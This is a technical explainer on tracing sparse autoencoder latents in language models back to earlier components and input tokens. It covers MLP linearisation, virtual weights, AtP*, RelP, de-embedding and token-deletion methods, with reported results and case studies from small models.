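If an SAE reads the residual stream directly, tracing a latent's pre-activation back one step is easy. The stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each component contributes the dot product of its output with the latent's encoder direction $e_k$. Latents are harder to trace in an SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer, because the layer's nonlinear neurons lie between the residual stream and the latent, and a latent often draws on many of them.

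MLP linearisation replaces the layer with its slope at one particular input. Let $r$ be the residual vector that enters the layer, and let neuron $i$ have input direction $w_i$ and output direction $u_i$. Leaving out constant terms, the latent's pre-activation is

$$p_k = \sum_i \sigma(r \cdot w_i)\,(u_i \cdot e_k)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the neurons' nonlinear function. Differentiating with respect to $r$ gives a direction in the residual stream:

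$$v = \sum_i \sigma'(r \cdot w_i)\,(u_i \cdot e_k)\, w_i$$

Near $r$, the latent depends roughly on the residual stream's component along $v$. A neuron contributes to $v$ if its output direction overlaps with the latent's encoder direction $e_k$ and its activation is sensitive to small changes in its input. For an SAE trained on the residual stream after the layer, $e_k$ is added to $v$, because the stream also carries $r$ past the MLP unchanged.

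Every earlier component with output $c$ then gets the score $c \cdot v$. This is attribution patching of the pre-activation with a zero baseline, restricted to the direct path from the component through this MLP to the latent. If an early head also influences a later head, that indirect effect is attributed only to the later head, whereas a full backward pass would attribute it to both. Dot products of $v$ with the token embeddings (de-embedding), or with what a head copies from each earlier token, extend the trace to the input text.

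Researchers can continue the trace through earlier layers. For an attention head with output-value matrix $W_{OV}$, the vector $W_{OV}v$ is the direction to trace at the positions the head copies from. Tracing through an earlier MLP requires another linearisation, and its approximation error compounds with that of the first.

The size of the error depends on how curved the layer's function is. For an MLP that computes $x^2$, the slope at $x = 3$ is 6, so the input's score is $3 \times 6 = 18$, twice the layer's actual output of 9. The direction $v$ also changes between prompts, because each neuron's slope depends on its input. In small models, the directions computed on texts that strongly activate a latent tend to be similar, so researchers can average them into a more general description of the latent. On texts where the latent is inactive, the directions vary more and the approximation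 is less reliable.

### Virtual weights between latents

If an SAE is available for the earlier component, the trace can end at latents rather than at a whole head or layer. If we write the component's output as the SAE's reconstruction, with activations $h_j$ and decoder directions $d_j$, plus the error $\varepsilon$, its score splits into

$$c \cdot v = b_{dec} \cdot v + \sum_j h_j\,(d_j \cdot v) + \varepsilon \cdot v$$

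The virtual weight from latent $j$ to the target is $d_j \cdot v$. Multiplying $v$ by the whole decoder matrix gives the virtual weights of all the earlier latents at once. A virtual weight is the latent's contribution to the target per unit of activation, so multiplying it by $h_j$ gives the contribution on a particular prompt. Even a latent with a large virtual weight contributes nothing on a prompt where it is inactive.

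Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced latents in GPT-2 small this way, using SAEs for the word embeddings and for the output of every attention and MLP block. One target latent, in the output of the second attention block, is active inside square brackets. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an earlier latent for opening brackets contributed about 104 per cent of the target's activation at "1", 103 per cent at "2" and 314 per cent at "3". Contributions can exceed 100 per cent because others are negative. A latent for closing brackets suppresses the target, which is why the figure is so high at "3", just after the inner bracket closes. On average, 84 per cent of the opening-bracket contribution came through a single attention head. The label "inside square brackets" correctly describes when the target is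 active, but it doesn't show that the network computes this by offsetting opening brackets against closing ones.

The virtual weight between two latents is the same on every input if no MLP lies between them and normalisation and attention stay fixed. An MLP between them makes the weight depend on $v$, so a connection found on one prompt may be weaker or absent on another. To avoid this, Ge and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, whose connections to earlier latents do not depend on the input.

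If the error's share $\varepsilon \cdot v$ is large, a list of upstream latents leaves out much of the target's input. Ge and colleagues remove the error terms from their circuits because nobody can interpret them, but acknowledge evidence that these terms help the model perform.

### What the calculation holds fixed

A transformer normalises the residual vector before each block by dividing it by a measure of its size. Researchers often treat this divisor as a constant, which keeps the contributions additive but ignores how components affect one another's scale. Suppose the residual vector is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, and normalisation divides by the length to give $(0.8, 0.6)$. One component contributed $(4, 0)$, and the latent depends only on the second coordinate. With the divisor fixed, the component's score is zero. Removing the component leaves $(0, 3)$, which normalises to $(0,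 1)$, so the latent's input rises from 0.6 to 1. A component can therefore suppress a latent by being large, and a trace with a fixed divisor will not detect this effect.

Differentiating through the normalisation step can be worse than treating its divisor as fixed. Normalisation cancels any rescaling of the whole residual vector, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. Nanda expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the final layer, but it did not, because a patch to the whole stream is large and lies partly along that direction. The problem should matter less for patches to small components, since two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. He suggests fixing the divisor as long as the model doesn't use normalisation to carry out part of its computation, and says whether models do so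 is an open question.

Fixing the attention weights has a larger effect on how researchers interpret a latent. In a trace of the surname latent, the repetition signal would appear to come from the first "Alvarez" through a particular head. The trace would not show that the head attends there because the two words match, so the researcher would miss the comparison that detects the repetition. If the first "Alvarez" were replaced with "Okafor", the head would attend elsewhere in the real network, but a calculation with fixed weights would still have it attend to that word.

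Ge and colleagues deal with this by tracing the attention score separately. Before the softmax, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top$. If both residual vectors are sums of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position. They applied this to a latent that fires on the second "Web" in "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM" and promotes the token "M". With attention fixed, most of the latent's activation traced back to latents for the earlier "M", chiefly through one head. Tracing the attention score showed that the head attended to that position because a latent for "Web" at the current position matched a latent at the earlier one that indicates "the previous token was Web". This second trace makes it clear that the network copies whatever followed the previous "Web", whereas the first alone would suggest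 that the latent copies an "M" from earlier in the text.

Scores for pairs still don't fully explain attention, because the softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. A pair that raises the score for one position may barely change its weight if the position already receives most of the attention.

### Correcting the gradient: AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects for two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, small changes to its queries or keys (the vectors compared to compute attention weights) barely alter those weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full patch would move the head's attention elsewhere. AtP\* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest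 of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Estimating a latent's new pre-activation and then applying the ReLU uses the same idea.

The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the measured quantity by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, and the component looks ten times less important than it is. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the gradient through the layer that causes the cancellation reveals the direct effect.

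They tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the total number of forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, counting both the estimates and the activation patching used to check them. Plain attribution patching clearly outperformed the alternatives they tried, which included patching random subsets of components, and AtP\* improved on it. In a factual recall example with the 12-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax correction. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not on another. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons over a set of prompts.

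These experiments test how well AtP\* ranks components, and Kramár and colleagues present no evidence on how closely its estimates match the true effect sizes. A high AtP\* score is therefore a reason to test a component, but it does not measure the component's share of a latent's activation. They discuss SAE latents as a possible application but did not test the method on them. For cases where missing a component would have serious consequences, they also describe a statistical check that patches random subsets of the low-ranked components to put an upper bound on the largest undetected effect.

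### Replacing the gradient: relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference $a' - a$ but multiplies it by a different coefficient, taken from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer, ideally keeping the total the same. In a transformer, this largely amounts to treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass. *RelP* needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

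A neuron with the SiLU activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a gate that lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $x$. At $x = -1.28$, the gate is about 0.22 and the output is about $-0.28$. This is the function's minimum, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates that the input has no effect. If we instead treat the gate as a constant, we correctly estimate that setting the input to zero changes the output by about 0.28.

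RelP also treats the divisor in the normalisation step as a constant. Many recent models have MLPs that multiply two functions of the same input, which causes the double counting seen in the $x^2$ example. RelP corrects for this by halving the gradient at that step. In the example, this would reduce the estimate for $x = 3$ from 18 to 9.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". They measured how well each method's scores correlated with those from activation patching. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP, both rounded to two decimals.

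| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
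| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP was better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the gains for MLP outputs were often very large. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already good in most models, so the difference was small. Both methods did worst on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, where RelP's correlations were between 0.55 and 0.62. One model isn't enough to show that RelP gets worse with size, but this result is a reason not to assume that correlations above 0.9 carry over to larger models. The prompts also all followed the same few templates.

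Two studies have compared RelP with integrated gradients on SAE latents. Both selected the latents with the highest scores on a subject-verb agreement task and measured how much of the model's performance remained when only those latents could vary. In Pythia 70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found RelP about as good as integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and also fixed the attention weights. They found RelP slightly better for SAEs trained on MLP outputs but no better for SAEs trained on the residual stream. In both studies, RelP needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

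Both studies treated latents as possible causes and measured their effect on the model's preference for one verb form over another. Neither tested how well RelP traces the activation of a latent in the middle of the network, where the threshold matters. RelP treats a ReLU's gate as a constant, but this doesn't change the gradient, because the slope is already 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. For the repetition signal in the surname example, RelP would therefore give the same estimate as attribution patching, $-2$ instead of $-0.3$. Researchers who use RelP on a latent still need to trace the pre-activation and confirm by activation patching that removing the highest-scoring components turns the latent off.

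## Tracing a latent to the input tokens

Activating examples highlight the token at the position where a latent fires. By the middle of the network, however, the residual vector there also contains information that attention heads have copied from earlier tokens, and the latent may be responding to that. In the court reports, the highlight falls on the second "Alvarez", but the latent would not fire without the first.

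In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues use "locality bias" to mean the assumption that a component can be described by its immediate representation at the token where it fires. This assumption can also fail in vision models. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a "Despair" latent that is most active on a patch of background floor, although attribution traces the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The cause can lie in any direction in an image, but most language models attend only backwards, so in text it must lie in the highlighted token or earlier ones.

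### De-embedding

The simplest method shows which tokens would activate a latent directly, without any context. Let $E_t$ be the embedding of token $t$ and $e_k$ the latent's encoder direction. The de-embedding score of the token is

$$s_k(t) = E_t \cdot e_k$$

Computing $W_E e_k$ gives the scores for the whole vocabulary at once, without running the model or collecting any text. For an SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer, the direction $v$ from MLP linearisation replaces $e_k$.

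Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, applied this to a transcoder latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they inferred that the latent generally fires on Polish surnames. "Polish" may be slightly too narrow, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, but the list alone suggests surnames.

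A high-scoring token is only a candidate, because the latent's bias or the rest of the residual vector may still keep the latent from activating. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore test their candidates in the model. They consider only tokens whose scores are extreme outliers, with a threshold of 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. An unreadable list of tokens also doesn't show that a latent is meaningless. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that a latent can have a precise role in directing attention without matching any recognisable token.

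### Scores for each head and source token

De-embedding covers only the token at the latent's own position. To find out what arrived from elsewhere, we can split up the output of each attention head. Source position $j$ contributes

$$c_{h,j} = a^h_{ij}\,(x_j W^h_{OV}) \cdot e_k$$

to the latent's pre-activation at position $i$ through head $h$. Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$, and the remaining factor measures how far the copied information points in the direction the latent reads. Dunefsky and colleagues derived this score for transcoder latents, and it works equally well for an SAE that reads the residual stream, provided that the normalisation stays fixed.

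Here is an invented example. A latent fires on "bank" in texts about rivers. On the sentence "A river had flooded the bank", its activation breaks down as follows:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "bank", through its own embedding | +1.2 |
| "river", through one attention head | +0.9 |
| "the", through the same head | +0.1 |
| Bias | −0.8 |
| Total | 1.4 |

The highlight would fall only on "bank". The scores show that "river" contributes most of the rest, and that "bank" without supporting context would still give an activation of $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. The latent should therefore fire weakly on "bank" in its financial sense, which someone who looked only at the strongest examples would probably miss.

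Replacing "river" lowers the latent's activation by 0.9 if the head's attention stays fixed, but the replacement can also change where the head attends. Suppose the head gives 0.6 of its attention to "river", whose copied vector would add 1.5 to the activation at full attention, so "river" contributes $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$. The head gives 0.2 to "the", which would add 0.5 at full attention, and the last 0.2 to "A", which adds nothing. If we replace "river" with "pipe", which also adds nothing, and hold attention fixed, the activation falls from 1.0 to 0.1.

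In the real network, the head attended to "river" because something in that word matched something in "bank". "Pipe" may not match. Since a head's attention weights always sum to one, the freed 0.6 must then go to other tokens. If it goes to "flooded", which also suggests water and is worth 1.0, the head makes up most of the loss. If it goes to "bank" itself, whose copied vector might suggest finance and be worth −0.5, the head now lowers the latent's activation.

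| Where the 0.6 of attention goes | Contribution | Activation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river" (original sentence) | +0.9 | 1.4 | |
| "pipe" (attention held fixed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "flooded" | +0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| "bank" | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The score of 0.9 still correctly measures what reached the latent from "river" in the original sentence, but it doesn't predict what the network would do with other sentences, which a description of the latent has to cover.

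The scores also refer to positions, and a position can hold information from several words. The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at "river" just before the head reads it. If the head is in a later layer, earlier heads may already have added information to that vector from other words, such as a place name at the start of the paragraph. Dividing the 0.9 among the input words then requires tracing $x_j$ back through every earlier layer.

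### Embedding times gradient

A single backward pass can cover all of these steps. If $x_i$ now stands for the embedding of the token at position $i$, its input attribution is

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Arora and colleagues use this formula for MLP neurons, and it applies to latents in the same way. The gradient runs from the latent back through every layer to the embeddings, so it includes every path by which a token could have contributed. This is in effect attribution patching with a baseline of zero for each embedding, so it works better on the latent's pre-activation than on its activation. The baseline is artificial because no token has a zero embedding.

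*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) extends the idea to a group of latents. It starts with an importance score for each latent and carries these scores back through the SAE's encoder and then the language model, which gives one number per token for the whole group. This is convenient when a prediction depends on many latents, but it can't show which token activated which latent.

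The result depends on what the backward pass treats as constant. Arora and colleagues use the RelP rules and keep the attention weights fixed, so the scores at any layer add up to the output logit being traced. In a network with no other paths, applying these rules to the invented latent's pre-activation would give the 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 from the table, leaving out the bias.

An ordinary gradient also passes through the queries and keys that set the attention weights, so "bank" would get some of the credit for the head's attention to "river". If the attention weights are held fixed, all of that credit goes to "river".

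Some evidence suggests that the choice of rules matters in practice. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* compared several ways of attributing a latent to image patches, and a relevance method for transformers did better than plain gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by repeatedly altering the input. These results come from vision transformers, so they are only suggestive for text.

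### Deleting and replacing tokens

The most direct test is to change the text and run the model again, which lets attention shift as it normally would. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated this for the MLP neurons of a six-layer language model. The procedure needs only activations, so it would work for latents too.

They began with the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and found the token with the highest activation in each. Starting from that token alone, they added the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reached at least half its value on the full text, and they discarded everything earlier. They then replaced each remaining token in turn with a padding token and calculated its importance:

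$$\alpha_j = 1 - \frac{h(\text{text with token } j \text{ replaced})}{h(\text{original text})}$$

A token scores 1 if the neuron's activation drops to zero without it and 0 if replacing it makes no difference. In the invented example, the importance of "river" would be 0.64 if attention stayed fixed, 0.21 if the head's attention shifted to "flooded", and 0.86 if it shifted to "bank".

Next, they used DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, to suggest substitutes for the important tokens. They kept each new text on which the neuron retained more than half its activation. This shows whether the neuron responds only to one particular word, such as "river", or also to related words, such as "stream" or "canal". Finally, they merged the texts into a graph that lists the activating tokens and the context required for each.

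The graph can predict activations on new text, so Foote and colleagues could test it. They built each graph from ten of the neuron's top 20 examples and tested it on the other ten. They compared the graphs with a table of the tokens on which the neuron had fired, which ignores context. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted.

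| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Token table: precision | Token table: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The token table is the extreme case of locality bias. In the last layer it still caught most firings, but on average only a fifth of the firings it predicted were real. Adding context nearly doubled the precision. The graphs also got worse in later layers, which Foote and colleagues attribute to the neurons there being more complex, so that ten examples don't fully cover their behaviour. When they shortened the context step by step, neurons in later layers needed much more of it to stay active than those in earlier layers.

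Foote and colleagues also searched the finished graphs for ones in which the same token appeared both as context and as an activating token. They found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence. To see this pattern in the neuron's top examples, a person would have had to notice that the words had nothing in common except that each had appeared earlier in the text.

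The procedure can still miss a cause. Suppose "the bank" alone activates the invented latent at 0.5, and "flooded the bank" brings it to 1.1 because the head shifts its attention to "flooded". Since 1.1 is more than half of 1.4, the pruning stops there and discards "river" without measuring its importance. The graph also matches exact tokens at fixed distances, so "a river had recently flooded the bank" would need its own example. The model rarely or never sees a padding token in the middle of a sentence during training, so part of the measured effect may be a reaction to the unusual input.

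### How far back the causes lie

Arora and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's input attribution comes from nearby text. They chose 128 MLP neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran the model on the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents. For each neuron, they took the 20 strongest examples, for positive and negative activations, and calculated the share of attribution that fell on the preceding tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. In later layers, local context was less and less sufficient.

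The cut at 128 tokens excludes any dependence on earlier text, so the measurement may understate how far back causes can lie. On the other hand, it relies on gradient scores computed with attention held fixed, and Arora and colleagues didn't check them by deleting the distant tokens. The result is also for neurons, and latents might depend on nearer tokens, particularly in an SAE trained on the residual stream, where the current token's own embedding is part of the latent's input.

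Available measurements test whether short inputs activate a latent, and this differs slightly from tracing its activation back to the input tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that 76 per cent of the latents in a public SAE for layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small fired on some single token with no other text before it. A minority of the layer's latents did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

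The latents in GPT-2 small look much more local than the neurons in Llama, but a latent that fires on an isolated token can still depend on context in real text. The invented latent would count among the 76 per cent because "bank" alone activates it at 0.4, although "river" accounts for most of the difference between that activation and those on its strongest examples. GPT-2 small is also far smaller and older than Llama 3.1 8B.

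Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that the training data are partly responsible. Common tokens and short phrases occur so often that an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by devoting latents to them. They trained other SAEs with a lookup table that supplies a separate vector for each token, so that the latents no longer had to reconstruct the token. Fewer than 5 per cent of the latents in these SAEs responded to any single token, in a test that counted only strong activations. That stricter test means the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the locality of latents depends on the SAE's training as well as on the model.

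*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that, depending on the model, layer and data set, between 30 and 78 per cent of the top-ranked latents it studied had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens. These figures describe where latents fire but do not show what causes them to fire. For example, the invented latent fires on only one token, but its activation depends on a word several places earlier.

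*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) argues that much of a residual vector has to encode the current place in the text and what comes next, which is a reason to expect many such latents. The paper trains SAEs on the average of the residual vectors over a whole span of text, which smooths out details of single tokens. A latent in such an SAE has no single firing token to highlight, so its examples can't mislead readers about the cause in the same way, but they also give fewer clues to where the cause is.

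Depth is only a rough guide to whether a latent is local. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) surveys the attention heads in GPT-2 small. In the first layer, it lists latents that detect the single word "of", but also a head whose latents track long-range context, such as headlines and sequential lists, and another head that detects repeated tokens.

### When token scores mislead

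Arora and colleagues found that in later layers, most of the input attribution went to the token that opens every sequence. They suspect an attention sink, a common pattern in which heads place surplus attention on the first token. They exclude this token from their results because it is the same in every text and so can't explain why a neuron fires on one text and not another. The shares they report for later layers are therefore shares of the remaining attribution, which is less than half of the total.

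Leaving the marker out can also hide part of a real cause. Suppose the first token in the invented sentence had a value of −0.5 for the latent instead of 0, and that without "river" the head would give it 0.8 of its attention, so that it contributed −0.4. When "river" is present, the head gives the first token only 0.2 of its attention, so it contributes −0.1. "River" has therefore raised the latent by 0.3 by drawing attention away from the first token, in addition to the 0.9 it contributes itself, but that 0.3 appears in the first token's score.

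De-embedding has a different problem in deep layers. The method assumes that a token's embedding reaches the latent unchanged, which is plausible in the first layer, where Dunefsky and colleagues found the surname latent. Many layers later, MLPs have added much processed information about the token, and a latent may respond to this instead of the original embedding. A word that the tokenizer splits into pieces is an obvious case, since no single embedding represents it.

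One remedy is to run each token through the model on its own and record whether the latent fires, as Dooms and Wilhelm did. This captures the earlier layers' effect on the token and takes one short run per vocabulary entry. They also found that the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the residual vector across GPT-2 small, as measured by the angle between the vectors. However, a latent's activation depends on only one direction, so more distant tokens could still affect it while barely changing the angle.

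Scoring tokens one at a time misses joint causes, just as patching components one at a time does. If a text mentions "river" twice and either mention is enough to activate the latent, both get an importance score near zero. Researchers can find such cases by replacing tokens in pairs, but a text of 128 tokens has 8,128 pairs, so they need some idea of which ones to try.

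## Case studies in small models: where tracing corrected a label and where it misled

In January 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda carried out an early test of several of the methods described so far by tracing five latents in language models with one or two layers. In models this small, researchers can follow most of the paths from the text to a latent, then check their conclusions by changing the text or removing a component. The project lasted two weeks, and the team described its results as preliminary.

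Both models have a 512-dimensional residual stream, eight attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Their training text was 80 per cent web pages and 20 per cent Python code. Each SAE has 16,384 latents and reads from an MLP layer, so the team linearised the MLP to trace a latent back to the residual stream. They searched about 1.6 million tokens of similar text for examples that activated the latents.

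The team finished every case they began, so no abandoned failures are missing, but the latents were not a random sample. Two were among the first frequently firing latents in their dictionaries, two came from an audit of how much latents depend on context, and the team chose the last "largely at random". Five cases chosen this way can show how tracing succeeds and fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does either.

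### A trigger missing from the examples

In the one-layer model, one latent fired on the token `('`, an opening bracket with a quotation mark, in its strongest examples. The next word was usually "django", a Python web framework, and "django" also had the highest logit weight. Nothing in these examples suggested a second trigger.

De-embedding ranked `('` first, as expected, but also gave a high score to the Hindi letter ह. When the team ran the model on a prompt containing ह, the latent activated on the letter, though less strongly than on `('`. Similarity between the two tokens' embeddings doesn't seem to explain this, because some tokens with embeddings closer to that of `('` don't activate the latent. The team could not tell whether the second trigger is useful to the model or the model just fails to separate the two tokens.

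Here tracing changed the label. The correction matters little in practice, since the letter is rare in English web pages and Python code, but someone reading the strongest examples could not have found it. Running the model on each token in the vocabulary, which is easy with one layer, would also have revealed the trigger.

The same latent shows why researchers test high-scoring tokens in the model. Attention head 3 contributed to it from earlier closing brackets, and head 0 from the openings of lists of strings, so the heads apparently help establish that the text is code. When the team de-embedded head 3, many closing brackets scored highly, but the top token was "Illustration", which had no effect in the prompts they tried. They later suspected that its high score was an artefact of treating the MLP as linear. But they had not studied when head 3 would attend to that word, so they couldn't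 rule out contexts in which it matters.

### A context supplied by one head

Another latent in the one-layer model fired on "is" in texts about theology and politics. Its logit weights were little help, because the tokens it promoted included "rael", "manifested", "aroused" and "assertEquals", a command from software tests.

Tracing separated the contribution of the word "is" from that of its context. The word contributed through its own embedding and through head 0, which attended to the word itself. The context contributed largely through head 4, which drew on tokens such as "spirit", "Plato" and the "ism" of "fundamentalism". De-embedding this head gave a coherent list that included "mythology", "soul", "existential", "Death" and "Divine". The team suggested that models may compute many latents for a word in a particular context this way, with the word contributing directly and a few heads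 collecting related words from earlier in the text.

The trace explained the label and mostly confirmed it. It might also have supported a narrower one, since the words that head 4 picks up concern religion, death and philosophy more than politics. The team kept the original label, but a text on tax policy would be a good test of it.

### Odd tokens that work and punctuation that goes missing

A third latent in this model fired on "is" after "it", often with punctuation before the "it". The latent promoted words such as "advised", "conceivable" and "recommended", which fit sentences that begin "It is advised that". The examples and the logit weights together already gave a sensible label.

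Tracing confirmed most of it. "Is" contributed directly, and "it" contributed through head 0, whose three highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "it". Head 1 was harder to understand. On actual examples it seemed to contribute a little from punctuation, but its 20 highest-scoring tokens were unrelated fragments such as "stitial", "undes" and "consc", and the full stop ranked only 9,097th. The team tested some of these tokens in short prompts:

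| Prompt | Activation on "is" |
|---|---|
| "then it is" | 1.390 |
| "stitial it is" | 1.521 |
| "undes it is" | 1.626 |
| ", it is" | 1.733 |
| "It is" | 1.820 |
| ". It is" | 1.903 |

The fragments are real triggers in the sense that they raise the activation above its value after "then". But a comma raises it more than either fragment, and no punctuation appeared near the top of head 1's list. De-embedding correctly picked out tokens that looked like noise but missed the comma, which anyone reading the examples would have noticed.

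The original label also needs qualifying. Putting a full stop before "It is" raises the activation by 0.083, or less than 5 per cent, so the latent hardly depends on punctuation. That comparison may understate the effect if the model treats the start of a text like the start of a sentence. Still, "'it is', slightly stronger after punctuation" seems a better label than the one the examples suggested, and a few handwritten prompts were enough to find it. The circuit analysis explained how the word "it" contributes to the activation, but was misleading about the rest.

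### When attribution and ablation disagree

The last latent from the one-layer model fired on `'t` at the end of words like "doesn't", and more weakly on misspellings such as "dont". De-embedding also gave `'t` the highest score, with high scores for "wont", "didnt" and "not". The examples could not show whether the latent also depends, through attention, on the first part of the word, because `'t` almost never occurs without a beginning such as "don" or "can".

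On one example, direct attribution put attention's total contribution at 0.34, excluding a constant term and the start-of-text token. This suggested that attention was unimportant. But when the team replaced the attention output with its value from a text on which the latent did not fire, the latent's activation changed by 1.12, more than three times as much.

The team thought the MLP might explain the gap, because attribution holds the MLP's slope fixed, while replacing the attention output lets the MLP respond fully. The baselines also differ. Attribution compares the attention output with zero, whereas the replacement came from another text and might itself have lowered the latent's activation. The two figures therefore don't measure the size of the linearisation error, but they do show that attribution was a poor reason to dismiss attention. The label survived because it concerned only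 the token. A circuit based on attribution alone would have left out something the latent depends on, and the team did not find out what.

Another experiment with this latent tested the linear approximation more directly. The team linearised the MLP on a text that strongly activates the latent, then added the resulting direction to the MLP's input on five other prompts, each consisting of "The quick brown fox" and one more word. They measured the latent's score before its bias and ReLU. If the MLP were linear, the score would rise by the same amount every time.

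| Last word | Score before | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "testing" | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| "test" | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 |
| "eat" | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 |
| "will" | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 |
| "dont" | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 |

The direction always raised the score, but twice as much for "dont" as for "testing". It works best on inputs like the one it came from. This makes it less useful for finding unexpected triggers, which are often unlike the latent's usual inputs.

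### Dense connections in the two-layer model

In the two-layer model, the team studied a latent in the second MLP layer that fires on the apostrophe opening a value in a Python dictionary, such as the one before "John" in `{'name': 'John'}`. Here the causes could include latents in the first MLP layer, so the team computed the virtual weights from all of them. They found that 512 of the earlier latents scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, rather than the few strong connections they had hoped for.

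The 512 latents that pass the threshold make up about 3 per cent of the dictionary. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent, or some 370, would pass it anyway. Many of the 512 may therefore mean nothing, and we can't tell from the count alone whether the circuit is diffuse or has a few strong connections among many weak ones. Also, only the active latents contribute on any one text, and there may be few of them.

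The strongest connection explained little, because the earlier latent fired on much the same texts as the later one, with an apostrophe after `':`. The earlier latent often fired strongly where the later one fired weakly, and vice versa, but both would get the same label from the examples alone. Another highly ranked latent fired on `="`, and a third fired on a token that displayed as gibberish.

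The team considered two explanations for the density. The model's own connections might be dense, or separately trained SAEs might fail to find units with sparse connections. They suggested training SAEs on several layers together to encourage sparse connections. Three of the four team members soon turned to transcoders.

To check whether the virtual weights predicted real effects, they also added each earlier latent's decoder direction to the second MLP's input. On the prompt `{'name': '`, where the later latent is strongly active, the effects matched the weights well. On `{'name': testing testing`, where it is inactive, the weights did not predict the effects. The 512 connections therefore describe what strengthens or weakens the latent once it fires, but may not describe what makes it start firing.

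Attention was easier to interpret. The contribution of head 2 in the first layer came from the `':` just before the apostrophe, and the head's attention fell steeply for tokens further back, which confirmed the label. Tracing back through both MLPs gave high scores to `="` and `':'`, which also introduce a value after its name. One of the latent's weaker examples also contained `="`, so "start of a value" may be a better label than one that mentions only Python dictionaries.

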